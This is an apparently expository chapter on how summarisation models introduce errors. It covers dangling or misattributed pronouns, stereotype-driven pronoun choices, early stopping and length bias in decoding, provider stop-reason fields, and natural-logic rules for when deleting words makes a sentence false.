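Suppose a site printed the headline "Treasurer Anna Reyes quits" above the bullet point "She resigned on Monday". Readers could tell from the headline who "She" was. But the training example contains only the article and the bullet point, and training penalises the model unless it gives "She" a high probability as the first word. After enough such examples, the model will sometimes open a summary with a pronoun, even though its own summaries have no headline above them to identify the person.

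A summary by the pointer-generator could be an example of this. The article ran under a headline about the Justice Department's "questionable battle against FedEx". It said that prosecutors can treat a corporation like a person, and continued: "It's a practice the Supreme Court has approved of for over a century." The summary kept the second statement without the first. Readers who saw the headline might have guessed that the practice was prosecuting companies, but the summary alone doesn't tell them what the practice is. Lux and colleagues labelled the sentence as one from which no meaning could be inferred.

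The example does not show where the fault came from, because the sentence is an exact copy and copying out of context explains the fault equally well. Lux and colleagues suggest that the references could bias systems towards this style, but they did not test it. Dangling pronouns are rare in XSum outputs, which gives the suggestion some indirect support because XSum's references usually name or describe people, though those one-sentence summaries differ in other ways too. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on the original references and once on references with the missing names restored, then compare the pronouns in the outputs.

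### Mentioning somebody else in between

A summary can name the right person and still mislead readers with an ambiguous pronoun. For example, a summary of the Reyes story might read: "Deputy treasurer Maria Hale was charged with fraud in March. Her boss, Anna Reyes, resigned on Monday. She denies the charge." The source supports every sentence if "she" means Hale. But Reyes is the subject of the previous sentence, so many readers will take "she" to mean her. Some will get it right because "charge" points back to Hale, but they would lose that clue if the model paraphrased the last sentence as "She denies wrongdoing".

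The summariser caused this by changing the order. In the source, the denial directly follows the sentence about Hale. Adding a sentence from elsewhere in the article, or shortening two paragraphs into one, can also separate a pronoun from its antecedent.

The model itself can also lose track of which pronoun belongs to whom. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied this with short texts that end in a gap. In one of them, a technician goes by "they", the next sentence describes a customer who goes by "she", and the model must then supply a pronoun for the technician. There are three ways to choose:

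- Binding uses the pronoun that the text gave to the technician, "they". This is the correct answer.
- Recency repeats the last pronoun in the text, "she".
- Stereotype uses the pronoun that the model associates with technicians, "he".

People make almost no mistakes on this task. But Gautam and colleagues (2024), who devised it, found in earlier work that a single sentence about another person reduced models' accuracy by 34%.

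To find out why, Trinley and colleagues examined the internal workings of ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In their main experiments, on six of the smaller models, they ran a model on two different texts and transferred part of its internal state from one run to the other. If that part carried, say, the binding between technician and pronoun, the model's answer should change to match the other text. At the best position in each network, the answer changed as predicted in 62% to 100% of cases for binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for stereotype. So all three processes were active in the same models, and none dominated throughout. A combination of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices.

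In a summary, the wrong pronoun can turn a statement about one person into a statement about another. If Reyes's deputy were a man called Mark Hale, and the model had just used "her" for Reyes, recency would favour "She denies the charge" over "He denies the charge", even if the denial were Hale's. The summary would then attribute the denial to Reyes.

These tests don't measure how often this happens in summaries. The test texts are artificial, and the researchers compared only the probabilities of the pronouns, because a word such as "the" sometimes had a higher probability than any pronoun. A model that can generate any word may avoid the problem by repeating "the technician".

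### Settling what the source left open

Sometimes a pronoun in the source is ambiguous. In "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late", "she" could be either of them. A faithful summary has to keep both readings, as in "Surgeon phones nurse about delay", whereas "Nurse running late" keeps only one.

A short summary pushes the model towards choosing one person. If the summary starts with a person, the first word has to be "Nurse" or "Surgeon", because no single word means "one of the two, but it's unclear which". Suppose the model gives "Nurse" a probability of 0.55 and "Surgeon" 0.45. Greedy decoding will write "Nurse" every time, so a small difference in probability becomes a definite statement. Sampling will name the nurse 55% of the time and the surgeon the rest, but the source supports neither answer.

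That preference can come from associations between jobs and gender. *Rewriting History* (2025) used WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs that mention two professions and differ only in the pronoun's gender. The models it studied favoured men for some professions and women for others. *GRUFF* (2026) measures the same kind of bias in German, where the bias can override the grammatical gender that articles and nouns mark.

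The best-known evidence from summaries concerns Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications, messages and emails on Apple devices. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026), the non-profit AI Forensics created ambiguous scenarios with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. It reported that 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those followed gender stereotypes.

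Together, these percentages imply that for every 100 ambiguous messages, about 52 summaries would assign the pronoun according to the stereotype, 25 would assign it against the stereotype, and 23 would not assign it to anyone in particular. If stereotypes had no influence, about half of the assignments should match them by chance, so 67% is a clear but moderate bias. The 77% is more serious for faithfulness, because an assignment is equally unsupported whether it follows the stereotype or goes against it.

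In another test by the organisation, with 900 scenarios about characteristics such as religion, disability and sexual orientation, the model invented an association in only 15% of cases. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes two of these scenarios. In one, the source does not specify which of two clients tested positive, and the summary assigns the result to the gay client. In the other, one of two panellists doesn't know the topic. The model may have picked a person much more often in the pronoun scenarios because "she" seems to identify someone, while "one of two" makes it clear that the person is unidentified. However, the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

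The reported sizes of the study are hard to reconcile. AI Forensics gives 70,000 scenarios for the profession test alone, while The Decoder reports more than 70,000 scenarios but also describes the whole investigation as an analysis of "more than 10,000" summaries. Either number is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the results. A greater concern is how well the scenarios represent real messages. AppleInsider quotes AI Forensics' own report as calling them "synthetic constructions" and acknowledging that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. The 77% therefore applies only to ambiguous messages and does not measure how common they are.

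It also does not apply to language models in general. Apple's model runs on the device and has about 3 billion parameters, but size alone does not explain its errors. On the 900 social scenarios, AI Forensics found that Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters, invented associations in 6% of cases, compared with 15% for Apple's model. AI Forensics gives no such comparison for the ambiguous pronouns.

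### Turning "I" into the wrong speaker

In a news article, "she" may refer to the same person for a whole paragraph, but in a conversation "I" refers to a different person whenever the speaker changes, and "you" depends on whom the speaker is addressing. A third-person summary has to replace "I" and "you" with names or other pronouns.

*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) gives an example in which Lucas writes to Vanessa that he is waiting at the airport, and she answers that she is trying to get another ticket after a problem with her flight. A faulty summary reads "Vanessa is waiting at the airport." To avoid this error, a model has to connect the "I" in Lucas's message with the name in front of it. But Vanessa also writes "I", and she is the one trying to catch a flight, so a model that picks the person who best fits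 the topic would choose her. The summary is grammatical and plausible and contains no pronoun, so readers have little reason to doubt it.

Error counts can hide this problem. Zhu and colleagues classify it as an entity error because the finished sentence contains a wrong name and no pronoun. Their coreference category covers only pronouns and similar references that remain in the summary, as in "Vanessa is trying to get another ticket for themselves."

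Their dataset, DiaSumFact, contains 475 summaries with 1,340 sentences. Six models from 2022 or earlier wrote the summaries, so the error rates describe older models. Half of the 120 source dialogues were everyday chats from SAMSum, and the rest came from QMSum, which pairs meeting transcripts with questions about them. Working in pairs, twelve graduate students labelled the sentences and resolved their disagreements with one of the authors.

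| Type of error | Number found |
|---|---|
| Entity | 256 |
| Predicate | 106 |
| Coreference | 62 |
| Circumstance | 48 |
| Link between statements | 41 |
| Other | 42 |

Coreference errors made up 11% of the total, or about one for every 22 sentences. Entity errors were four times as common, but the published counts do not separate mixed-up speakers from other wrong names, so it is unclear how many errors came from a misread "I" or "you".

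The meeting summaries had a larger share of errors involving coreference or links between statements (24.0%) than the chat summaries (11.3%). Zhu and colleagues found that models trained on QMSum often copied long passages, including pronouns whose context was left out. Extractive news summaries have the same fault, although these models were free to rewrite the text.

The count of 62 is probably also too low, because the annotators did not count a reference as an error when its antecedent was missing from the input dialogue. This could happen because the models received only the parts of a meeting that were relevant to a question. The rule is reasonable for judging the models, which had no way to find the name, but readers of the summary still do not know who "he" is.

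The researchers also tested whether programs could find the errors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of errors it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best score for coreference errors was 0.29, from a classifier trained on reference sentences that the researchers had corrupted, partly by swapping pronouns. The classifier was 98% accurate on artificial errors of this kind, so real coreference errors evidently looked different from them.

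Another of their programs is interesting because it uses a summariser's own probabilities. It takes a name such as "Vanessa" in the summary, replaces it with each of the other names in the dialogue, and calculates the average log-probability of the resulting sentence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}, D)$$

Here *D* is the dialogue and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the sentence. If several alternatives score higher than the original name, the program reports an error. The researchers ran it with six summarisers. The highest score for entity errors was 0.37, and the highest for coreference errors, from another summariser, was 0.21. The low scores suggest that a summariser often assigns about the same probability to the wrong person as to the right one, in which case using it to rescore its own sentence will not help much.

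### Putting the names back

The obvious way to fix a bad pronoun is to replace it with a name. A program can do this after the summary is finished if it can identify which pronouns are wrong and whom they stand for. Both tasks rely on coreference resolution, in which software groups the expressions that refer to the same person or thing. For the Reyes story, one group should contain "Anna Reyes", "her" and "Reyes", and another "Maria Hale" and "she".

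Zhang and colleagues tried this on their extractive summaries. Their program resolved coreference in the source and the summary separately, then looked for expressions that were grouped differently in the two. It flagged 32 cases of incorrect coreference, of which 28 were real, fewer than half of the errors annotators had found. The program then replaced each faulty expression with the first one in the correct group from the source, which repaired 16 of the 28, or roughly a quarter of all the known errors.

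In the Reyes summary, the replacement would work well. The first expression for Hale is "Her deputy, Maria Hale", so the summary would become "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. Her deputy, Maria Hale, denies the charge." Readers would then know who denies the charge, but not what the charge is. If the summary were only "She denies the charge", the same replacement would produce "Her deputy, Maria Hale, denies the charge", which identifies Hale but leaves "Her" without an antecedent.

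Resolving a pronoun incorrectly does more damage than leaving it unresolved. If the software wrongly grouped "she" with Reyes, the main person in the story, the repaired summary would read "Treasurer Anna Reyes denies the charge." Readers of the original could see that a name was missing, but the repaired sentence names the wrong person and gives no sign of the error.

Zhang and colleagues attempted repairs only for incorrect coreference, although incomplete coreference was far more common. They did develop a way to detect incomplete coreference, by checking whether the summary first mentions a person or thing with a pronoun or a phrase like "the plan" when the source had introduced it earlier. The results correlated with the annotators' judgements at 0.48, compared with 0.21 or less for the five existing measures tested. Since the software has already identified the earlier expression, it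 could insert that too, with the same risk of choosing the wrong one.

Replacing pronouns in the source before summarisation avoids the need to find errors afterwards. Sentence 3 would become "Maria Hale denies the charge", and sentence 2 would begin "Anna Reyes's deputy". None of the 15 selections from the story would then contain a dangling pronoun. In conversations, "I" is easy to replace because the speaker's name precedes each message and "I" nearly always means that person, except in quoted speech. "You" is also easy to replace when there are two participants, but much harder when there are five.

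The drawback is that the summariser never receives the original wording. If the software changes sentence 3 to "Anna Reyes denies the charge", every summary based on the altered text can repeat the error, and a checker that compares the summary with that text will miss it. Ambiguous sources are a particular problem because software that must replace every pronoun with a name will turn "she was running late" into a statement about either the nurse or the surgeon.

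A coreference-aware summariser instead receives the groups alongside the unaltered source text. A wrong link can still mislead it, but the original words remain available as evidence against the link. This should help most where the model would otherwise confuse speakers or misinterpret pronouns. It is less certain to help with copied sentences, because a model may correctly link "she" to Hale and still copy the pronoun into a summary that never names her.

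A simpler safeguard for extractive systems is to select a sentence with a pronoun only together with the sentence that contains its antecedent. This requires no rewriting and cannot insert a wrong name, but it takes up space. In the Reyes story, including the short denial would also require sentences 1 and 2, so the summary would contain three of the source's four sentences.

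## Why does a model stop before its sentence is complete?

If a summary of the Reyes story breaks off at "Reyes will not face charges", the model may have produced an end token too early, or the output may have reached a length limit set by whoever runs the model. If the limit was the cause, the model's probabilities may be sound, and a higher limit would have let it finish the sentence. In both cases, the missing words determine whether the shortened statement is false.

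### When the short version scores higher

The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each additional token lowers that product, so long outputs tend to score lower than short ones, regardless of content.

Let the full output consist of *T* tokens, the last of which is the end token. A cut-off version keeps the first *t* − 1 tokens and then ends. Both versions share those first tokens, so their probabilities cancel out, and the cut-off version scores higher whenever

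$$p(\text{end} \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) > \prod_{k=t}^{T} p(y_k \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

The left side is a single probability, while the right side is the product of the probabilities of all the remaining tokens. Suppose 20 tokens remain, including the final end token, and each has a probability of 0.8. Their product is about 0.012. If the end token has a probability of 2% at the point of the cut, the cut-off version has a higher probability than the full one, even though the correct next word is 40 times as probable as stopping.

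The fewer tokens remain, the harder it is for the cut-off version to score higher than the full one. After "Reyes will not face charges", about six remain: "unless new evidence emerges", a full stop and the end token. If each has a probability of 0.8, their product is 0.26. Since "unless" has a probability of 0.8, an end token in its place can have at most 0.2, so the cut-off version scores lower. A model is therefore more likely to lose several sentences this way than one short final clause.

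A full stop makes the condition easier to lose. Suppose that after "Reyes will not face charges", the word "unless" has a probability of 0.6 and each of the next five tokens has 0.8. The full ending then has a probability of about 0.20. If a full stop after "charges" has a probability of 0.3 and the end token after it has 0.9, the short ending has a probability of 0.27. The short ending is more probable, so the output is "Reyes will not face charges.", which looks complete even though the condition is missing.

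What happens next depends on the decoding method. In the 20-token example:

- Greedy decoding continues, because 0.8 is more than 0.02. It never compares the totals.
- A narrow beam will probably continue too. If it has room for two candidates, two likelier words can push out the end token. A wide beam may keep the cut-off version, whose score is now fixed, while the longer candidate's score keeps falling. After 18 more tokens at 0.8, the longer candidate has dropped to 0.018 and ranks below the cut-off version.
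- Sampling stops at that point in 2% of runs. Top-p sampling may rule this out, because a few likelier words can fill the 95% that it keeps.

A more thorough search can return a worse text. The rule for ending the search also matters. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) reports that widely used programs stop once they have as many finished candidates as the beam has places, and discard the unfinished ones. One of those might have become a complete statement with the best score.

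When a chat assistant samples its output, the end token's probability at each step matters more than the total score. Even a 1% chance of stopping at each of 20 points would cut short about 18% of outputs.

### How often the short version wins

*Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho, 2021) measures how often translation models meet this condition. It cuts each reference translation at every possible point, adds an end token and compares the model's probability for the cut-off version with its probability for the whole. The oversmoothing rate is the share of cuts for which the cut-off version is more probable. A 25-token reference can be cut in 24 places, so a rate of 40% means that about ten cut-off versions are more probable than the full translation.

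The rates ranged from 34% for a German–English system to 56% for a Chinese–English one. Greedy decoding and narrow beams usually discard the cut-off versions before their better scores can count, so these rates are not the share of translations that were truncated.

Kulikov and colleagues blame the usual practice of treating the end token like any other. To stay below the product of many probabilities, its own probability in mid-sentence must be extremely small, and ordinary training has no term that enforces this. They added one, which gives each possible cut a penalty:

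$$\max\left(0,\; \log p(\text{end} \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) - \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log p(y_k \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}) + m\right)$$

Here *m* is a small safety margin. In the 20-token example, the first logarithm is −3.91 and the sum is −4.46, so the penalty is about 0.55. Training can remove it by pushing the end token's probability below 1.2%, or by raising the probability of each remaining token to about 82%. The researchers averaged the penalty over all cuts, combined it with the ordinary training objective, and used the result to further train systems that already worked.

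As they gave the penalty more weight, the German–English rate fell from 34% to 3% and the Chinese–English rate from 56% to 17%. The systems predicted the reference translations about as well as before, and wide beams shortened the output less. But translation quality improved only with beams much wider than normal, and wide beams still did worse than narrow ones. The penalty reduced a risk that had seldom affected the output at ordinary settings.

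The researchers note that the rate should not be zero either, because some cut-off versions are well formed. A summariser might still need the penalty for sentences such as "Reyes will not face charges."

The most extreme truncation is an empty output. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that is guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. Because adding tokens can only lower a translation's score, the search can discard any partial translation that already scores below a finished one. The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens.

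Neither greedy decoding nor a beam of ten returned any empty translations. The beam of ten failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept the translations usable. Even a beam of 100 failed for 53.6%. A larger and more carefully tuned model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran this kind of search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 general instructions. The most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, and for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were. These are small models from 2023, but the results show that the problem was not confined to translation systems.

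Yoshida and colleagues argue that such results need not be the model's fault. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a tiny share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable single output once the bad share exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. A perfectly trained model would reproduce that ranking, but sampling from it would almost never produce a bad output.

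The same argument applies to sentences that break off, if some training references break off too. Kulikov and colleagues' penalty barely affected how well the models predicted the references on average, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a few truncated references would hardly change the average. Both causes may contribute, and the penalty works against either.

### Does this happen in summaries?

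There is less evidence on summarisation, and it is mixed. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites work by Cohen and Beck in which wider beams made summaries, translations and image captions worse. But *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) reports that BART's summaries became slightly more factual as the beam widened from 1 to 32.

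Length corrections in the search may explain some of the difference. In *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021), a study of translation and speech recognition, quality fell sharply as the beam grew from 1 to 800, but not when the search divided each score by the length of the output. The study also grouped the outputs that changed between a beam of 5 and a beam of 400. The smallest group, reasonable outputs with an end token too early, accounted for most of the loss in quality.

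Summarisers often use such corrections, and their outputs are not consistently too short. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) gives average lengths for eight datasets under beam search with a length reward. The outputs were longer than the references on three datasets and shorter on five. On CNN/DailyMail, the outputs averaged 82 tokens and the references 68. On XSum, without the reward, the outputs averaged 22 and the references 26. These averages do not measure how many sentences broke off, because a short summary can consist of complete sentences.

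In *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*, Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly counting unfinished sentences. They trained two older models, T5-base and Llama-2-7B, to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles in at most 250 characters. In tests of 500 summaries per model, 7.0% of T5-base's and 4.6% of Llama-2-7B's did not end in a punctuation mark. A token limit is an unlikely cause, because the models could write up to 512 tokens, far more than summaries of that length need.

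These percentages are only a rough guide to early stopping. Some of the summaries may have been missing just a full stop, while "Reyes will not face charges." would have counted as complete even if the model had stopped early.

Stergiadis and colleagues also tried cutting the text at 250 characters, which raised the shares of summaries without final punctuation to 16.2% and 11.6%. These increases of 9.2 and 7.0 percentage points nearly match the 9.8% and 7.6% of summaries that were too long before the cut. So cutting at a fixed length almost always leaves the last sentence without a full stop. A model that stops early can still put a full stop after an incomplete sentence, which makes the error harder to notice.

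### How a model keeps track of length

To predict the end token, a model needs some internal sign that the output is nearly finished. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this requirement in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* by training some networks with end tokens and others without. One task was to close nested brackets in the right order, in sequences ten times as long as those used in training. On the three versions of this task, the networks trained without end tokens scored 0.86, 0.98 and 0.96, while those trained with them scored 0.60, 0.68 and 0.68.

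The networks' internal states suggest why. The states of those trained with end tokens shifted steadily with position in the sequence, even though position did not matter for closing brackets. Past the training lengths, the networks entered states they had not encountered in training, and their predictions got worse.

In another task, the networks translated commands into sequences of actions. The states of networks trained with the end token stopped changing once that token became the most likely prediction, so forcing these networks to continue gave poor results. Leaving out the end token during training helped less consistently in translation from German to English.

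In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small networks to copy a sequence two, three or four times and then stop. Some of them encoded the number of tokens left to write. When Dräger changed the whole internal state between copies to roughly match the state with one fewer copy left, the network stopped one copy early and reproduced the shortened sequence perfectly in 94.4% of cases.

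So a network can produce the right content and still stop at the wrong time. These results come from small recurrent networks on artificial tasks, and Dräger notes that researchers still don't understand what makes a model produce the end token. If a summariser also relies partly on length, it may stop at the usual length of its training summaries, even if the current sentence needs another clause.

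### Correcting for length

Developers can counter the bias towards short outputs by changing how outputs are scored, preventing the model from stopping early, or training it to write to a given length, but each method can cause new errors.

Length normalisation divides the logarithm of an output's probability by its number of tokens, so that the search looks for the best average. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, calls this method heuristic but widely used. Suppose the two versions in the 20-token example share ten earlier tokens, also at 0.8 each:

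| Version | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 11 | −6.14 | −0.56 |
| Full | 30 | −6.69 | −0.22 |

The cut-off version has the higher total log-probability but the lower average. But ranking by average also favours padding. Ten more tokens with a probability of 0.9 each would raise the full version's average to −0.19, even if they added nothing useful.

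In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, normalisation gave translations of about the right length, even with exact search. But these translations scored slightly lower on quality (36.4) than those from an ordinary beam search of width ten without normalisation (37.0). The researchers concluded that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the underlying model.

A length bonus adds a fixed amount to the score for every token. In the example, the full version has 19 more tokens and scores 0.55 lower, so any bonus above 0.03 per token puts it ahead. Too large a bonus favours rambling output. According to Stahlberg and Byrne, both bonuses and normalisation often need retuning when the beam size changes.

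Such settings also affect some models more than others. When Stergiadis and colleagues switched the beam search from a neutral setting to one that favoured long outputs, the share of summaries over 250 characters rose from 10.2% to 57.4% for T5-base, but only from 1.0% to 2.0% for Llama-2-7B.

A minimum length blocks the end token until the output has a certain number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source. This prevented empty outputs, but exact search still favoured short ones, often choosing translations only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

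Forcing a model to write to an exact length makes it more likely to leave its last sentence unfinished. *STRONG* (2023), a study of legal summaries, found that this happened when models could not stop before a set number of tokens. One summary broke off after "for the assault on the complainant, to". When the same model could choose where to end, it finished by reporting that the court had dismissed the appeal.

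*The Summary Loop* (2021) addresses the length limit during training instead. Its summariser often left sentences unfinished when it reached the maximum length without producing an end token, so the training procedure penalised every summary without one. This teaches a model to finish within the limit, but it could also reward ending early, because the procedure checks only for the end token.

A length-conditioned model receives the desired length as part of its input. Stergiadis and colleagues put an instruction such as "up to 250 characters" before each article, with the limit based on the length of the article's reference summary. They also weighted errors on the end token ten times as heavily as errors on other tokens, so that the model would learn where references end.

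With greedy decoding on CNN/DailyMail, the extra weight reduced the share of overlong summaries from 37.2% to 18.6% for T5-base and from 21.0% to 12.4% for Llama-2-7B. It did not help on the English part of XL-Sum, a multilingual news dataset. The researchers suspect that the models had already learned to be brief from the dataset's many very short reference summaries.

The extra weight raises the end token's probability where the token belongs, whereas Kulikov and colleagues' penalty lowers it where the token does not belong. A high enough weight makes outputs too short. In a test with a fixed limit of 250 characters, a weight of 1,000 eliminated overlong Llama-2-7B summaries but reduced ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap of two-word sequences with the reference, from 17.3 to 12.2.

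### Asking a language model for a length

The usual way to control the length of a current language model's summary is to ask for it, for example "in 80 words". *BeLLMan* (2025) tested models of several sizes by having them summarise 100 research papers ten times each, at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Within each family, larger models generally kept closer to the target, and GPT-4o came closest overall. Adding "exactly" to the request also helped the one model it was tested on.

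In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), most models tended to write too much when simply asked for a certain length. They came closer to the target when the prompt had them count their words as they wrote. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) also uses prompting alone and reports about 99% exact compliance, though it also reports that even the strongest models of the time struggled with strict limits.

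Models' trouble counting their own output seems to be part of the difficulty. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared three small models' estimates of their output length with the true length, and the errors grew as the texts got longer. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was much better at counting words than tokens, and also better at keeping to word limits than token limits.

*Plan-and-Write*, by contrast, found that most models did better when the target was at least 500 words than when it was shorter. The two results are compatible because one study measured absolute errors and the other relative errors. Missing the target by 30 words is a 30% error if the target is 100 words, but only a 6% error if it is 500.

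Exceeding the requested length does no harm unless a hard limit cuts off the excess. In an example on OpenAI's help page about response length, a developer asks GPT-5 for a summary of about 80 words and sets a limit of 120 tokens. At a typical rate of four tokens for every three words, that is enough for 90 words, so a summary more than 10 words over the requested length would lose its ending.

In practice, the limit may be tighter still, because many current models write hidden reasoning first. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, those tokens count towards the same limit and can use it up before any visible text appears, so OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. A limit that a developer set only to control costs can cut off a sound summary mid-sentence, even when the model handles its end token correctly.

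### Catching a cut without reading the text

An application can detect this kind of truncation from a field that comes with the output. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* and OpenAI's guide document the following values:

| Provider | The model ended its output | A token limit ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `end_turn` | `max_tokens`, or `model_context_window_exceeded` if input and output together filled the available space |
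| OpenAI | `completed` | `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` |
| Google | `STOP` | `MAX_TOKENS` |

The program should check this value before it shows or stores a summary. If a limit ended the output, the program can try again with a higher limit or ask the model to continue. Anthropic also suggests adding a notice that the response is incomplete, which would at least warn readers that the sentence "Reyes will not face charges" may be unfinished.

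An application that keeps only the text discards this information. The field also does not record cuts made later, such as when an app shortens a finished summary to fit a phone screen.

Stop sequences are strings, chosen by the developer, that end the output as soon as they appear. OpenAI's help page gives the example "6.", which would end a numbered list after five items. In a summary, the same string could match the start of "6.5 million" and cut the sentence off before the figure. Anthropic reports this kind of stop with a separate value, but Google uses `STOP` for both a stop sequence and a natural end.

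The field may not be completely reliable either. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that an unfinished GPT-5 response arrived without the expected marker, although GPT-4.1 had labelled the same requests correctly. The cause is unclear, and this is only one report.

None of these values shows that a model produced its end token too early, because the provider records that as a normal finish. Anthropic's documentation even describes empty responses marked `end_turn`, typically after the model has received a tool result. If a model writes "Reyes will not face charges." and stops, the field has the same value as for a complete summary. Checking for a final full stop would not help either. An application would have to compare the sentence with the source or inspect the token probabilities.

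## When does dropping words make a sentence false?

A summariser has to drop most of the source's words, usually without harm. A deletion is safe if the shorter sentence must be true whenever the longer one is. "Anna Reyes resigned" is less informative than "Treasurer Anna Reyes resigned on Monday", but it must be true if the longer sentence is. "Reyes will not face charges" can be false even if "Reyes will not face charges unless new evidence emerges" is true. Natural logic, which judges inferences from the wording of sentences, offers a quick way to check whether a deletion is safe.

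### The natural-logic test

In *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, MacCartney and Manning (2008) give the basic rule that deleting a modifier preserves truth in ordinary contexts. In contexts that linguists call downward monotone, adding a modifier preserves truth, but deleting one may not.

The reversal happens because a modifier narrows a category. If Reyes resigned on Monday, then she resigned, so dropping "on Monday" leaves a true sentence. A negative statement rules out only the narrower category. If Reyes did not resign on Monday, she may still have resigned on Tuesday, so shortening the sentence to "Reyes did not resign" can make it false.

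"Not" is one of many words that reverse the rule. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) also lists "no", "few", "at most" and "fewer than", and *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) adds the "if" part of a conditional. "Every" reverses the rule only for the group it describes. These made-up examples apply the test:

| Source statement | Shortened version | Safe? | Reason |
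|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes resigned on Monday. | Reyes resigned. | Yes | Resigning on Monday is resigning. |
| Reyes did not resign on Monday. | Reyes did not resign. | No | She may have resigned on Tuesday. |
| Only Reyes resigned on Monday. | Only Reyes resigned. | No | Others may have resigned on other days. |
| Few rural councillors backed Reyes. | Few councillors backed Reyes. | No | Many urban councillors may have backed her. |
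| Every councillor who read the report opposed Reyes. | Every councillor opposed Reyes. | No | Those who had not read it may have backed her. |
| Every councillor opposed Reyes on Tuesday. | Every councillor opposed Reyes. | Yes | "On Tuesday" does not describe the group. |
| If police find new evidence against Reyes, they will charge her. | If police find new evidence, they will charge her. | No | The evidence may concern only Hale. |

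"Reyes will not face charges unless new evidence emerges" fits the pattern if it is read as "Reyes will not face charges without new evidence". Here "not" rules out only charges brought without new evidence. Dropping the "unless" clause can make the sentence false, because "Reyes will not face charges" rules out all charges.

Dropping words can make a sentence false even when it contains no negation. For example, "Hale will keep her job" does not follow from "Hale will keep her job unless a court convicts her". Dropping the condition makes the claim stronger because the condition limits when it is supposed to hold, whereas dropping a detail such as "on Monday" makes a claim weaker.

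Two reversals, such as "forbids" and "without", cancel out. Lecture slides from Stanford (2014) analyse the sentence "Every state forbids shooting game without a hunting license". A summariser can safely delete "hunting" because anyone with no licence at all also has no hunting licence. Deleting "without a hunting license" is unsafe because it turns a rule about unlicensed hunters into a ban on hunting.

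The slides also give an exception: "He is our first black President" is a plain affirmative statement, but it does not imply "He is our first president". "First" refers to the earliest member of a group, and dropping "black" widens the group, which may then include an earlier member. Superlatives behave the same way. For example, a city's tallest wooden building is rarely its tallest building.

MacCartney and Manning turned such rules into a program, NatLog, and tested it on 183 inference problems. It solved 43 of the 44 problems about quantifiers such as "every" and "at most", but only 129 of the 183 overall.

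### Words that cancel or suspend a claim

Some adjectives do not narrow the category that a noun names. A fake gun is not a gun, so deleting "fake" makes the description false. *Leveraging Linguistic Structure For Open Domain Information Extraction* (Angeli, Johnson Premkumar and Manning, 2015) describes a program that extracts facts by shortening sentences and has a list of such adjectives that it must never delete.

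A summary should also keep the word "alleged". If it shortens "Hale's alleged fraud" to "Hale's fraud", it may still be true, since the fraud may turn out to be real, but it is unfaithful because the source does not establish whether Hale committed fraud.

The effect of dropping a verb that introduces another verb also depends on which verb it is. MacCartney and Manning point out that "Jim refused to dance" rules out "Jim danced", while "Jim attempted to dance" leaves open whether he did. "Plans to" also leaves the outcome open, so "Reyes plans to sue the council" does not support "Reyes sues the council". "Managed to" is safe to delete because anyone who managed to do something did it.

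Dropping an attribution can also make a sentence false. One problem in NatLog's test set is to decide whether "ITEL won the contract in 1992" follows from a statement that Smith believed it had, and the correct answer is "unknown".

Even a system designed to check its deletions can produce a clause that the original sentence doesn't support. Angeli and colleagues wanted their program to extract only clauses that follow from the original sentence, but their standard example extracts "you should brush your teeth" from a sentence that attributes this advice to dentists. Few readers would object to that, but the same operation would turn "Prosecutors say that Hale stole the money" into "Hale stole the money".

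### Broken sentences and false ones

Some deletions make a sentence ungrammatical but not false. According to an article quoted by Lux and colleagues, the disease progeria "ages the body at eight times the normal rate". The summary by FAST-ABS-RL ended at "eight times". Readers can tell that words are missing, and many could guess them.

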